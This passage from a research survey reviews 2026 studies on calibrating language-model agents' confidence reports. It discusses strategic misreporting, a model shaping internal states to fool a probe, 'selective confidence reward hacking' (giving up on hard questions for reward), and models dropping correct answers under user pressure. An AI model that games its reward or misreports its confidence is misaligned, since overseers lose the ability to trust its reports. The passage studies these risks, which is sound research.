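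Average ECE over five sets of mathematics problems was 0.091, compared with 0.130 for a model trained on correctness alone and given a similar probe. Their accuracies were 61.8% and 62.1%. RLCR had an ECE of 0.189, but its confidence was written by the model rather than read from a probe, so the comparison also reflects that difference. On the easiest set, RLCR was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.065 compared with 0.133.

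Wang and colleagues also compared four rewards using the same kind of probe. On AIME 2025, ECE was 0.317 with a Brier reward at the final answer only, 0.171 with Brier rewards at intermediate points, and 0.123 with the margin. On AIME 2024, the corresponding figures were 0.224, 0.064 and 0.061. Most of the improvement came from scoring intermediate points. The comparison doesn't show that improper scores elicit better reports, because none of these rewards trained the reporter.

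The probe's readings aren't part of the model's input, so they can't affect its later steps. But the model's reward depends on them, so it might learn to produce internal states that make the readings inaccurate. Updating the probe throughout training makes this harder, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether it happened.

### Stated beliefs and the actions that follow

In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained agents on visual puzzles that require gathering evidence before answering. In one puzzle, the agent lifts cups to find a hidden object. Before each action, the agent writes which answers it thinks are still possible, and it can see its latest list on the next turn.

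The simulator is programmed with the rules of each puzzle, so it can calculate the exact probability of every answer given the evidence so far. One part of the reward compares the agent's action with what a planner would do with those probabilities. An optional part compares the agent's written list with the same probabilities, using a log score and a proper score for the decision that the list implies. If two of the four cups remain possible, the correct list scores −0.07, a list of all four scores −2.64 and a list of only one scores −9.92. The score doesn't depend on where the object is, so the agent gets no credit for a lucky guess. This also avoids the noise that Singh and colleagues found in forecasts scored on single football games.

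Sin and colleagues tried each part of the reward on Qwen3-VL-4B. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Reward | HiddenGames (trained on similar games) | Pro-Worlds (new puzzles) | RoboQuest (new robot tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
| Beliefs only | 24.6 | 14.6 | 19.7 |
| Actions only | 35.3 | 23.9 | 55.5 |
| Both | 35.9 | 21.7 | 45.8 |

Adding the belief score to the action reward made this model's lists more accurate. On HiddenGames, 57% of them matched the evidence exactly, compared with 39% for the action reward alone. But the agents trained on both rewards also answered sooner. When the list contained only one answer but the evidence still allowed several, they answered 95% of the time, compared with 44% for agents trained on the action reward alone. The belief score made the agents' actions follow their lists more closely, which was harmful when the lists were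 wrong.

This design comes closest to the difficult case in the theory, because a list can influence the next turn. Training compares several turns written at the same point in a puzzle and credits each turn only with its own reward, so a false list gets no reward for making the next turn easier. But within a turn, the list and the action share the same update.

Sin and colleagues also checked whether actions agreed with stated beliefs. When the evidence was insufficient and the agent's list still named several answers, untrained agents answered anyway on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the puzzles. After the main version of the training, which rewards only actions, the rate fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%. This check helps show whether an agent uses its stated beliefs, although an agent can act consistently on a list that it has reason to distort.

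### When the user argues back

The history can also damage calibration without any strategic behaviour. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question and then tried to persuade it that its answer was wrong. They measured ECE at each turn, using the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer as its confidence. On TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.064 for the first answer to 0.264 for the second. When they used the model's stated confidence instead, ECE rose from 0.220 to 0.417.

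Persuasion changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In about 24% of the conversations where confidence rose, the model had abandoned a correct answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) pooled over all turns was only 0.094, which would have hidden most of the problem at the second turn.

Their remedy, MTCal, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a probe on its internal state. It groups the answers at each turn by their original confidence, and the probe learns to predict each group's accuracy. On TriviaQA this lowered ECE to 0.050 at the first turn and 0.023 at the second. Every answer in a group has the same target, so a probe that fitted the targets perfectly would correct the level of confidence at each turn but would not help tell right answers from wrong ones within a group. The Brier score improved only from −0.222 to −0.200.

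The users' messages came at random from a prepared set, so they didn't depend on the model's confidence. In a second method, ConfChat, the probe's confidence helps choose the words of the reply, so it influences the answer it is about. But the probe is already fixed and gets no reward for that influence.

### Fitting a calibrator afterwards

MTCal trains a separate predictor on the agent's past attempts and leaves the agent unchanged. This is the main alternative to training the agent to report its own confidence. The predictor doesn't act and isn't rewarded for completing the task, so training gives it no incentive to cause a failure or ask for an easier question.

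Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, compute 48 features from the probabilities that an agent gave to its own words, such as how uncertain it was at the start and how much this changed between steps. A logistic regression, a simple weighted sum converted to a probability, turns these into one estimate for the finished attempt. The results for the agents' stated confidence and for the smaller of their two calibrators were:

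| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, calibrator | AUROC, stated | AUROC, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On the last set, nearly all of the improvement came from lowering confidence. The method learns from a few hundred labelled attempts, and with so little data it was more reliable than larger neural networks. But it needs the probabilities of individual words, which many commercial model providers don't release.

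Simple signals of this kind can match trained confidence reports. In Hathidara's offline tests, the untrained model's average uncertainty about its next word predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.741 in ALFWorld, 0.667 in TextWorld and 0.806 in WebShop. The trained reports reached 0.681, 0.722 and 0.850. Training made the model much more certain of its next word, and its average uncertainty then predicted outcomes worse than chance in TextWorld and WebShop.

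These signals aren't reliable on every task. Oh and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on simulated customer-service tasks and found AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.65 for the average log probability of the words and 0.52 to 0.69 for stated confidence.

A calibrator can also look better than it is if it uses information available only after an attempt ends. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, 77% of attempts that finished in three steps succeeded, but only 13% of those that reached the six-step limit did. One of their baseline calibrators used the final number of steps. Zhang, Xiong and Wu's features also describe the whole attempt. Such features are fine for deciding whether to accept a finished result, but an engineer who wants to stop a failing attempt early needs a calibrator trained on unfinished attempts.

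*Divergent Paths* (2026) addresses that problem, particularly the version that Hathidara's agent failed to solve in ALFWorld. Its predictor compares an unfinished attempt with a few earlier attempts at the same task whose results are known. This suits tasks that an agent repeats often, but it doesn't help on the first attempt at a new task.

### The missing test

None of these experiments tests for strategic misreporting, meaning a false report that earns the model more reward through its effect on later events. Most of them couldn't have found it:

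| Experiment | Source of the confidence | Can it change later inputs? | How training uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hathidara | Agent, at every step | No | Own score and final result, shared with the action |
| *The Confidence Dichotomy* | Agent, with its answer | No | One reward for the whole episode |
| Wang and colleagues | Probe, during reasoning | No | Margin rewards the reasoning; log loss trains the probe |
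| Sin and colleagues | Agent, before every action | Yes | Own turn's reward only, shared with the action |
| Zhang and colleagues (MTCal) | Probe, at every turn | Only with ConfChat | Squared error trains the probe; the model is fixed |
| Zhang and colleagues (48 features) | Regression, after the attempt | No | Log loss trains the regression; the agent is fixed |

No published experiment appears to have combined the conditions under which the theory predicts problems. Such an experiment would have to let a model's confidence reports influence what happens next, credit those reports with the later rewards, and compare them with an independent estimate of the right probability.

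The closest evidence comes from single-answer tasks, where a model gave up on hard questions when the Brier term was doubled. Tan and colleagues call this selective confidence reward hacking. The search agent trained with RLCR in *The Confidence Dichotomy* seems to have done something similar on most questions. In both cases the model changed its answers to suit the reward, but its reports of failure were accurate.
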